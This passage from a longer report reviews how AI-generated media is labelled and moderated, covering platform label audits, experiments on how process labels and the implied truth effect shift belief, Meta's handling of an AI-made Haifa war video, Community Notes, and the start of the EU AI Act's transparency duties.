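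The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, advises newsrooms not to treat AI detectors as definitive classifiers of "real" and "fake". Even when a detector correctly flags a file, the result shows only that AI was involved.

### Whether platforms pass the information on

Most people will never upload a file to a checking tool, so they depend on the platform to read any record or watermark and show them the result. Indicator's first audit, published in October 2025, tested this with 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (about 33%), and Pinterest did best, at 55%. According to Indicator, Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its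 own tool.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the files Indicator posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Indicator also found that Google was adding C2PA data more consistently.

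These were easy cases, because each file came from a company that had promised to help identify AI output, and each platform had promised to label it. A forger could use a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting.

Some of the failures occurred because companies marked files in different ways. Meta's AI tool did not seem to add Content Credentials, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news organisations, says Meta instead used a field in IPTC's older photo metadata. Instagram recognised that field in some images, but IPTC says LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta's Oversight Board has also criticised the company's use of the C2PA standard.

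A label appears only if the generator adds a mark, the mark is still in the file when it reaches the platform, and the platform reads the mark and chooses to display a label. If each of these four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66% of posts would get a label. Some platforms fail at the last step. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the leaders of C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

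The checking tools are also unreliable. On 2 August 2026, laws in California and the European Union began requiring companies that make AI generators to give the public a way to check whether a file was made with their products. Indicator and WITNESS then looked for such tools from thirteen companies. They found detectors for six, and Indicator reported that the two organizations had fooled all but one of the detectors.

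## What labels do to readers

When a platform recognises an AI-made item, it usually adds a short label such as "AI-generated". The label describes how the item was made, but viewers mostly need to know whether to believe it. Researchers have found that people often take these labels as judgments of whether the item is true.

### Labels about process and labels about truth

A process label describes how an item was made ("made with AI"), while a truth label gives a verdict on its claims ("false" or "misleading"). Software can add a process label as soon as it reads a watermark, but somebody has to check the claim before adding a truth label, so process labels are much easier to apply to millions of posts.

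The table shows where accurate process labels help or mislead readers who treat a label as a warning and a missing label as reassurance.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Picture made with AI** | Misleads: the label makes readers doubt a true claim | Helps: the label makes readers doubt a false claim |
| **Picture made without AI** | Helps: the missing label reassures readers about a true claim | Misleads: the missing label reassures readers about a false claim |

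An accurate truth label would mark false claims, whether the media behind them is synthetic or real, and leave true claims unmarked. The synthetic waves at Gordon's Bay belong in the top right of the table. The old photograph of Saddam Hussein that people passed off as Nicolás Maduro belongs in the bottom right, where a process label cannot help because the media is not synthetic.

In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). The posts made true or false claims and used AI-generated or ordinary pictures, with six posts for each combination. One false post used an ordinary photograph to claim that someone had seen an unknown species at Chernobyl. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw labels on every AI picture, and a third group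 saw wrong or missing labels on one in three posts.

The results matched three of the table's four cells. People rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. But the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Belief in true claims with ordinary photographs did not change significantly.

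Labels did not improve discernment overall. Average d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a small and barely significant difference. Participants also relied on labels they did not fully trust. In the group where every label was correct, 67% said they had noticed AI pictures without labels, although there were none.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm. Half of its AI pictures accompanied true claims, so a label didn't help readers judge whether a claim was true. The researchers had to rewrite the captions of false posts to get enough true posts with AI pictures. If realistic AI pictures of news events mostly accompany false claims on real platforms, some suspicion of labelled posts is reasonable.

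### How much labels change belief

An earlier paper, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), reports two experiments with 4,976 people in total. In the first, 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true. Each participant saw some headlines in their original human-written form and others rewritten by ChatGPT. Half the participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and the other half said how willing they were to share them.

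An AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by an average of 2.66 percentage points, while a label reading "false" lowered it by 9.33 points. The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. It also lowered the perceived accuracy of human-written headlines by about 2 points when the researchers deliberately mislabeled them as AI-generated. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so dislike of the text does not explain the lower ratings.

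*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found a similar penalty among 3,861 British adults, selected at random from postal addresses to represent the population. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page that resembled the BBC's website. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing it to ChatGPT.

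The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also made readers less interested in learning about the policy, but had no significant effect on their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in online news. Readers saw only one labelled article, so these results do not show how seeing hundreds of labels would affect them.

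Political messages can also remain persuasive after readers learn that AI wrote them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports this result from a test with 1,601 Americans. Similarly, a deepfake confession still had some influence on people who had been warned about it. A label that slightly lowers accuracy ratings may do little to hinder a propagandist who wants to change opinions.

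Lin and Zhang had 433 people rate short science texts and found that an AI label made correct ones less credible and false ones more credible. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, each participant saw eight posts about food safety and disease in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo. With so few posts, the result may depend on their wording. It conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that labels lowered belief in both true and false headlines, but neither result suggests that process labels help people tell true from false.

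Truth labels can shift readers' judgments further. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate 21 political headlines. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, ranging from "accurate" to "inaccurate", and their ratings rose or fell accordingly. A wrong verdict could presumably mislead readers just as easily, so the usefulness of truth labels depends on the accuracy of the checking behind them.

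### The implied truth effect

If a platform labels some doubtful items, readers may assume it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with fact-checkers' warnings on headlines, and in 2020 they named it the implied truth effect. In their first experiment, a warning lowered belief in a headline by about 3.2 points out of 100, and seeing warnings on some headlines raised belief in the rest by about 1.1 points.

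AI labels can have the same effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025. Six posts had AI-made or AI-altered pictures, and six had photographs of real events. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the AI pictures were labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

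| Picture | Change in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI picture labelled "AI-generated" | −9.1 |
| AI picture labelled "Misleading" | −9.3 |
| All pictures without a label | +1.9 |
| Genuine photographs | +2.4 |
| AI pictures without a label | +1.1, not significant |

The two labels may have worked equally well because the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI. The increase in belief in pictures without a label was about a fifth as large as the direct effect. Part of this increase was beneficial, because people were right to believe genuine photographs of real events more. The harmful part, greater belief in unlabelled AI pictures, was too small for the experiment to confirm.

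*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports the effect with a much larger sample. In its two experiments with 11,044 people, labelling only some AI pictures made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' finding about ordinary photographs with false captions is also consistent with the effect. Altay and Gilardi looked for it in headlines and did not find it, so it may be specific to pictures, or too small for their test to detect.

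Even a small rise in belief in unlabelled false posts can matter, because they greatly outnumber labelled ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 false posts contain AI pictures, and a platform labels eight of the 25, about the rate that Indicator's March 2026 audit found for TikTok. If belief falls by 9.1 points for each labelled post and rises by 1.9 for each of the 92 unlabelled posts, average belief in the 100 false posts rises by about one point. The platform would have to label at least 18 of the 25 AI pictures for average belief to fall.

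This calculation assumes that all unlabelled false posts gain 1.9 points, an assumption that Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test. Labels can also have the opposite effect on the content around them, as they did on reliable news in Miotto and colleagues' experiment.

### Labels that admit they may be wrong

A platform could try to prevent false reassurance by telling users that its labels are incomplete. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, describe an experiment that would test this. All participants would imagine a platform that automatically labels AI content. Half would also learn that its software can miss AI-made posts and wrongly label human-made ones. Everyone would then rate the same four posts, two true and two false, on how accurate and trustworthy they seem and how likely they are to be AI-made. They would also say whether they would share or check each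 post.

The paper is about a tool that uses simulated participants to find flaws in surveys, and it gives no results for this experiment. Six people tried out the questionnaire and commented on its wording. Whether admitting errors improves readers' judgment is therefore still unknown.

*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a prototype social media feed that displays an AI detector's accuracy, error rates and known weaknesses alongside the creator's explanation of which parts of a picture involved AI and why. Fifteen viewers used it to assess nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They found the creators' explanations useful and questioned the detector's reliability, but even when they approved of an explanation, they did not always trust what the picture showed. A sample of fifteen can reveal problems with the design but is too small to measure how much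 it changes belief.

People may rely on labels even when they have general doubts about them. Most participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study suspected errors in the labels but still followed them. A warning might work better if it explained what a missing label means, since "some labels are wrong" leaves readers to work that out.

### How often people act on labels

In experiments, researchers place labels where participants will see them and sometimes tell participants to read the text. People scrolling through a feed may not notice the labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) gives rare figures from real use, covering "AI info" labels on posts other than advertisements from 1 to 29 October 2024.

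| Platform | Label views | Actions on labels | Actions per 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 380 billion | 26 million | 7 |
| Instagram | 1 trillion | 60 million | 6 |
| Threads | 150 million | 480,000 | 320 |

On Facebook, people acted on a label, for example by clicking to learn more, about once in every 15,000 views (0.007%). This rate is approximate because Meta reports its totals only as "over" a given amount. The figures also predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, and people may respond differently now.

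Meta counts a label view whenever its app displays the label, whether or not anyone reads it, so a person who scrolls past 500 labelled posts adds 500 views. The number of actions is also a poor measure of influence, because a person can read "AI info", become suspicious and move on without clicking. The figures show that people very rarely open labels, but not how many people notice them.

Other evidence suggests that many people miss or disregard labels. In Adena and colleagues' experiment with protest photographs, only 52% of readers who had seen a labelled AI image later said it was AI-generated.

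Hardly anyone clicks on an AI label for more information, which is a bigger problem when the label is vague. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recount that Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" after users complained that Meta had wrongly flagged their images. The new wording does not tell viewers whether AI created a picture or only retouched it. Gong, Peng and Cui (2026) concluded from their experiments that ambiguous AI labels can also reduce users' engagement with a post.

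### The dilemma for newsrooms

A newspaper that uses AI to tidy a reporter's prose has to decide whether to tell its readers. Readers generally want to know, but they may trust the newspaper less once they are told. This loss of trust extends well beyond journalism. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. LeeYouk, who attributes the experiments to Schilke and Reimann, adds that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

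More detailed disclosure does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues had 40 people in a laboratory read short articles that ChatGPT had adapted from real news reports. Some articles carried no disclosure, and others carried a single line, such as a statement that an AI tool had largely generated the text. The most detailed disclosure was a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article, and gave an email address for reporting errors.

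Only the detailed disclosures lowered trust scores and made people less willing to subscribe, yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred them. Participants also looked up sources more often when an article carried a disclosure, especially a detailed one. Prajod and colleagues had treated such checks as a sign of lower trust, but participants said in interviews that they had mostly looked up sources because the topic interested them. Media-literacy teachers also recommend checking sources.

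With 40 participants, the study could detect a large effect but easily miss a modest one. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, the "AI-generated" label caused a drop of 0.27 standard deviations. A comparison of 40 people's ratings under two conditions would detect a drop that size less than half the time. That the study found no penalty for one-line disclosures is therefore weak evidence that they are harmless. The articles also came from an invented outlet, so participants could not weigh the disclosure against past experience of the outlet's accuracy.

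In Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read a definition of "AI-generated" before they saw any headlines. The label had no significant effect when participants were told it meant that AI had only improved a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from the journalist's sources. When they were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings about as much as it did with no definition. People who see an unexplained label apparently assume that no journalist was involved.

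The two studies' results may differ because Altay and Gilardi gave a short definition once, while Prajod and colleagues put a whole paragraph above each article, which may have kept drawing attention to the AI. More detail can also improve trust in a label without improving trust in the article. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that detailed labels on social media images seemed clearer and more trustworthy and did not reduce engagement, but it focused mainly on the labels.

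The kind of explanation a newsroom gives may matter as much as the amount. Toff and Simon, whose work Altay and Gilardi review, found that labelled articles lost much less trust when they came with a list of the sources the AI had used. LeeYouk reviews research in which people were more accepting of AI-made news images when the stated reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money. Even when the reason was privacy, they trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs.

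The penalty for labelled articles falls mostly on honest publishers. AI content farms conceal their use of AI, so their articles avoid the penalty unless someone else labels them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites evidence that people penalise AI-written text mainly when they believe it is mixed with human writing, as it is on most news feeds. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) warns that lower engagement with labelled posts could discourage people from disclosing AI use.

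A newsroom could reduce the loss of trust with one specific line, such as "AI checked the spelling; a reporter wrote this article", and a link to the details. Most participants in Prajod and colleagues' study who preferred short disclosures wanted that option. But if newspaper readers behave like Facebook users, very few will follow the link, so the line has to make clear what the journalist did.

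## What platforms require, and how they enforce it

A platform can label a post, which leaves it up and lets viewers judge it for themselves. It can also show the post to fewer people, stop paying its creator, delete it or close the account behind it. Platforms use each measure under different conditions, and a fake can escape all five for months, as one did on Facebook after the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran.

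### What triggers each measure

Much of what outsiders know about moderation at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, comes from its Oversight Board. This panel can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, and it asks the company how it made them. The table relies mainly on the Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*.

| Measure | What triggers it at Meta |
|---|---|
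| Disclosure by the poster | The post contains realistic video or audio that someone made or altered digitally, or (since December 2026) a realistic AI image |
| Automatic AI label | Software finds signs of AI, such as data that a generator left in the file |
| "High Risk" label | Meta's policy staff decide that altered media is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important |
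| Fact-check label | A partner organisation outside the United States rates the post, for example as "false" or "altered" |
| Community Note | Enough contributors who usually disagree find a user's note helpful |
| Demotion | A fact-checker's rating, some automated flags, or (since December 2026) a missing AI label |
| Loss of payments | Meta has flagged the content as misinformation or clickbait |
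| Account removal | The account misrepresents its owner's identity, inflates engagement or breaks other rules on behaviour |
| Deletion | The post is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes |

Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) says the company removes misinformation only in the two situations in the last row. Most other false posts stay up, and the remaining measures determine how many people see them and what warning they carry.

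Several of these measures depend on people outside Meta. The poster has to disclose using AI, the generator's maker has to mark the file, and fact-checkers or volunteers need time to examine it. Software works faster than they do but cannot establish whether a claim is true.

Demotion could be powerful, because in the simple resharing model even a small cut in the rate of sharing greatly reduces the total number of shares. Outside the United States, some of Meta's automated systems demote a suspicious post while it waits for a fact-checker, while others only add it to the queue. The treatment depends partly on the country and language.

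### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began bombing Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), the video lasted 23 seconds. Text over it read "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". Iranian missiles were falling on Haifa, a city in northern Israel, at about that time. The page claimed to be a news source, but the user who posted the video was in the Philippines.

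The video closely resembled one from TikTok that fact-checkers at the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) had found to be AI-generated. Unrealistic white birds flew through the scene, and several commenters said it was AI. It still drew more than 700,000 views.

Six users reported the post nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems did not select it for human review. On the day it appeared, a misinformation classifier put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. This was not unusual, because Meta flags more posts than they can review. One of the six users eventually appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on the platform. The complaint did not clearly show that this user knew the video was fake.

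Meta had three labels for such material, and each failed for a practical reason. It could add the "AI info" label automatically only to still images, using data left by the generator. For video, it relied on the poster to disclose the use of AI, which a page posing as a newsroom was unlikely to do. The "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" labels required a decision by Meta's policy staff, and nobody had referred the video to them. The staff examined it only after the Board took the case in November, and decided too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

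Meta also declined to delete the video, partly because no local partner had warned that it was dangerous. The Oversight Board agreed that the video was unlikely to cause imminent violence but objected to Meta's reliance on the lack of warnings. Many of these partners had told the Board that Meta was becoming less responsive to them, so their silence was poor evidence that a post was harmless.

Meta's crisis measures made little difference. The company had activated its crisis protocol for both countries, but this did not change its automated moderation. It had also designated the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. It had fact-checking partners in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran.

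AFP's work on the TikTok video might have covered the Facebook copy too, because Meta extends a fact-checker's rating to identical and nearly identical posts. The Board suspects that the added text made the Facebook copy too different to match. Broader matching would let fact-checkers cover more posts with the same effort. If they rated 100 videos a day, they would cover 500 copies if each rating reached five, and 2,000 if each reached 20. But broader matching could also catch a news report that shows the fake in order to debunk it.

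Meta eventually removed the video because the accounts behind it had broken its rules, which it could establish without deciding whether the video was real. When the Board asked who ran the page, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, which also removed the page and the video. One account had misrepresented its owner's identity, another belonged to the owner of a disabled account, and the third had broken the rules against artificially increasing engagement. Until its removal, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a scheme in which viewers pay creators.

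### The ruling and Meta's response

On 10 March 2026, almost nine months after the post appeared, the Board ruled that Meta should have given it a "High Risk AI" label. The post was already gone, so the ruling came too late to warn its viewers. The Board had also found several other unlabelled versions on Meta's platforms weeks after the original.

The Board has less power over policy than over individual posts. Meta can accept or reject its policy recommendations, according to the human rights organisation WITNESS. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Mansour describes how Meta responded on 8 May to the seven recommendations in this case. Mansour co-chairs the Board and so is not a neutral judge of the response.

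| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Stop depending on outside partners to identify dangerous misinformation in a crisis | Already part of its work, according to Meta |
| Show Content Credentials clearly to users | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
| Add provenance data and invisible watermarks to the output of Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
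| Use the two "High Risk" labels much more often | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| Explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI | Assessing whether it is feasible |

Meta did not commit to applying "High Risk" labels more often, the change that would have helped most directly in the Haifa case. Mansour says some earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. Meta has fully or partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021.

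Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* describes an earlier case, in which someone had added chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, to footage of a protest. Meta's systems flagged the video, demoted it for users outside the United States and queued it for review. As with the Haifa video, fact-checkers never reviewed it, although fact-checkers in the Philippines had rated similar videos false. About 100,000 people saw it. The Board again agreed that Meta could leave the video up but said it needed a "High Risk" label.

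More user reports do not necessarily help either. In November 2025 a Hungarian political page posted an eight-second video, apparently AI-generated, of the opposition leader Péter Magyar. Hundreds of users reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, but Meta ruled that it needed no AI label. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network told the Board that Meta should label any post that carries a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public (EFCSN, 2026). In May 2026, when Magyar was already prime minister, the Board dropped the case without settling the question, after the user deleted the post (Oversight Board, *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, 2026).

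### Current rules on AI content

Meta tightened its rules on 2 December 2026 and now requires labels on realistic AI images, as well as video and audio, on Facebook and Instagram. An earlier Meta help page had specifically exempted images. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement saying that if Meta detects undisclosed AI in a post that needs a label, it will limit the post's reach and notify the creator.

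YouTube took a different approach in May 2026. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* says the company will add a label itself when one is missing. The table compares the two approaches.

| | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| What creators must disclose | Realistic AI images, video and audio | Realistic AI content |
| What needs no prominent label | Obviously unreal content and minimal edits | Unrealistic, animated or slightly altered content, which has a notice in the description |
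| If the platform detects undisclosed AI | It stops recommending the post | It adds a label |
| What the creator can do | Disclose the AI or ask for a review | Change the label, with some exceptions |
| Effect of disclosure on reach | The post can be recommended again | A label alone does not change recommendations |
| Repeated failure to disclose | Limits on the whole account | No penalty announced with the new labels |

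YouTube now puts its AI label directly below long videos and on top of the picture in Shorts, its brief vertical clips. Creators cannot remove the label from videos made with YouTube's own AI tools, or from files marked as fully AI-generated in their C2PA data. In other cases, creators can change a label they think YouTube applied by mistake, and a forger may be able to do the same. YouTube says a label alone does not affect whether a video can earn money, so a correctly labelled fake can remain profitable if it breaks no other rule.

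Meta gives creators a stronger reason to disclose their use of AI, because those who hide it can lose their audience. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reports that the limits also apply to Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person without saying so. Instagram had announced a similar policy for accounts built around AI-generated people, according to Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*. Both policies could affect the AI newsreaders and fake correspondents that content farms and propagandists use.

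The new rule would have limited the Haifa video only if Meta had detected the AI. InternetUA's *Facebook та Instagram каратимуть за прихований ШІ* (2026) says that Instagram will warn people at upload when it finds watermarks or other signs of AI, and that Meta admits its technology can miss content. A forger who uses a generator without watermarks may escape the penalty. Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, because Futurism has repeatedly found realistic AI videos that Meta failed to remove from its platforms.

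Mistaking real footage for AI-made content would also reduce its reach, and such mistakes could outnumber the correct detections if few posts are AI-made. A journalist can ask Meta for a review, but a breaking story may lose most of its audience before Meta answers. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's acknowledgment that its systems "may not always get this right". Instagram will also start marking photographs that users take with its own camera, which gives some genuine pictures evidence of their origin.

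TikTok has required creators to label realistic AI-made content since 2023, though Indicator's audits found many unlabeled AI-made posts there. In 2020, Twitter (now X) banned deceptive synthetic media likely to cause harm. X also relies on Community Notes to correct misleading videos.

### How Community Notes selects a note

X and Meta look for community notes that people who usually disagree with one another find helpful, an approach called bridging. A simple majority vote would let the larger or more active political camp publish whatever notes it liked. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* explains that Meta's algorithm uses contributors' past ratings to work out who usually disagrees. Meta publishes a note if its score passes a threshold and it breaks none of Meta's rules.

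A simplified version of the calculation gives each rater a position x, which is −1 for one camp and +1 for the other. For each note, the software finds the values of h and v that best fit

share of raters who find the note helpful = h + v × x.

Here v measures how much the note's support depends on the rater's camp, and h is the support that remains when the two camps count equally. Publication depends only on h. Suppose 80% of the raters belong to the first camp.

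| Note | Helpful, first camp | Helpful, second camp | Helpful, all raters | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Note A would win a majority vote, but if the threshold for h is 60%, bridging publishes only note B. A camp therefore cannot get a note published just by recruiting more raters on its own side.

However, requiring agreement does not ensure accuracy. If 95% of the first camp and 15% of the second find a correct note helpful, h is 55% and the note stays hidden. Corrections may therefore fail on the most divisive subjects, where false claims can do the most political damage. A false note could also pass if both camps believed it.

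The single scale causes further problems where people are divided in several ways. The Oversight Board warns that two political camps might agree on a note that harms an ethnic or religious minority. Coordinated accounts could also manipulate the ratings. An operator could have some accounts behave like members of each camp for months, then have all of them endorse the same misleading note. The Board advised Meta to keep the feature out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict, and initially out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

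### The end of American fact-checking

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce Community Notes. It did not consult the Oversight Board first, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*. Under the fact-checking programme, partner organisations researched a claim and gave a verdict, which could lead to a warning label. The programme still operates outside the United States, and press reports cited by the Board say Meta renewed its contracts for 2026 with less money.

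In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) examines the figures that accompanied the announcement. In a year and a half, more than 1.4 million American contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes, or about one for every 28 contributors and about 90 a day across three platforms. By comparison, Meta reported that users saw "AI info" labels on more than 360 million separate pieces of content on Facebook alone in 29 days of October 2024.

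More than 200 million Americans saw a Community Note in July 2026, but this figure does not include how many false posts had no note or how many people saw a post before its note appeared. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) compared notes on Instagram with one fact-checking website and found that they covered 3% of the false posts the website had debunked. The result might differ for another website, since fact-checkers and volunteers choose different posts to examine.

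That difference was visible in the November 2026 midterm elections, the first nationwide American vote since the change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that Meta's volunteers did not behave like professional fact-checkers. They added notes to politicians' posts, but some of the notes were not fact-checks. A count of notes therefore overstates the number of corrections.

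X did badly on a similar test. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports NewsGuard's finding that notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterms, including some that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted. Only 13 false posts had a correction, which implies a sample of about 190 if both figures refer to posts. NewsGuard chose the claims, and the two camps are least likely to agree on election claims, so notes may cover other subjects better.

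### Delays and measured effects

Mündges says that about 10% of the notes contributors write on X are published. Even the published notes arrive late. *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that hours typically pass before anyone writes a note about a misleading AI video, and contributors then have to rate the note.

The effect of a delay is easy to estimate if one knows how fast a post attracts views. If a share s of its eventual views come before the note appears, and the note cuts later views by a share c, then total views fall by

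(1 − s) × c.

Suppose a note halves a post's later views. It would cut total views by 25% if it appeared after half of the views the post would otherwise get, but by only 10% if it appeared after 80% of them. A note can still correct the beliefs of people who return to the post, but most early viewers never return.

VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos concluded that notes had failed to limit the harmful falsehoods that fuelled riots in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2024, partly because users hardly saw the notes. The Oversight Board received comments citing evidence that X's notes are far less likely to be rated or published in languages other than English.

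AI could shorten the first part of the delay. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) describes building software that drafts notes on election rumours for X, where users with diverse views must still approve them. Drafts that arrive within minutes would help, but they would not make opposing camps agree any sooner. DiResta also reports that six AI writers run by X now dominate Community Notes. Users may trust a note less if they learn that X's own software wrote it, since much of the programme's appeal is that the corrections come from other users.

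### Removal, demotion or a label?

Meta once relied more on deletion. Its rule on manipulated media covered only certain AI alterations, so a clip of President Joe Biden that a user posted in 2023, edited without AI to suggest inappropriate behaviour, broke no rule. Meta says its Oversight Board then recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it, and the company began labelling a wider range of content in May 2024. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková, 2026) reports that in July 2024 Meta moved its manipulated media section from the content it removes to the content it labels.

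The case against deletion rests on freedom of expression. The Board applies a test from international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must follow clear rules, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. The law binds governments, but Meta has committed to respecting human rights. In the Biden case, the Board held that preventing people from being misled is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression. Deleting every false or synthetic post would remove honest mistakes and satire along with fabricated news. It would also require Meta to know what is true while events are unfolding. Meta states in its policy, which Čejková quotes, that a general ban on misinformation would be "unenforceable".

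Some Board members answered that imminent violence is too narrow a test for harm. During a war, fakes can also make it harder for people to find the information they need to hold governments to account. These members argued that a "High Risk" label should come with demotion or removal from recommendations, which they considered proportionate in a conflict, but they did not ask Meta to delete the Haifa video. At present the label does neither, although a user who tries to share the post may see a warning first. A demoted post is still available to anyone who looks for it, but the user who posted it may not know it has been demoted, so demotion needs clear rules and a right of appeal as much as deletion does.

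The effect of demotion on people's beliefs is less certain. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram by about 70% for more than 15,000 users over three months. The researchers found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media, political attitudes or polarisation, even among users who had previously seen the most from these sources. Most people see little from such sources, so a 70% cut may remove only a few posts. The experiment also changed only individual users' feeds, whereas demoting these sources for everyone would reduce their income, and some might stop publishing.

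Čejková objects to labels for a different reason: they leave verification to users, who vary in how much attention they pay and how much they know about the media. In a Czech video from early 2026, for example, an AI version of a real television newsreader announced that a prominent cardiologist had died after someone pushed him under a metro train. The video used footage from an unrelated incident in New York. An AI version of the doctor then promoted a miracle cure. Viewers could not have learned from an "AI info" label whether the doctor was dead or the cure worked.

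Platforms can label far more posts than fact-checkers can examine, and a mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken deletion. Labels also leave viewers free to judge the content. But the case for labels is weaker for a fabricated news report, because the viewer knows less than the platform, which can investigate who runs an account, what else it has posted and how it earns money without asking users to do anything.

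The Czech video was taken down after the fact-checking project Demagog flagged it, probably under Meta's ban on promoting miracle cures. The profile that posted it was soon active again and spreading other manipulated content. Čejková therefore wants platforms to be held more accountable when the same accounts repeatedly spread such material, and to have to show that their measures work. Meta's new limits on repeat offenders go part of the way, but they apply only to accounts that fail to disclose AI, so they will not affect an account that labels its AI videos correctly or spreads false stories with old footage.

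## What the law requires

Platforms can drop their own rules, as Meta did with fact-checking in the United States. Several governments now also impose legal duties, mostly to disclose the use of AI rather than to avoid publishing falsehoods. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers the companies that make AI generators and the people who publish what those generators produce.

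### Who owes what under Article 50

Article 50 distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than purely personal, non-professional activity. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

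| Duty | Who owes it | Main exceptions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
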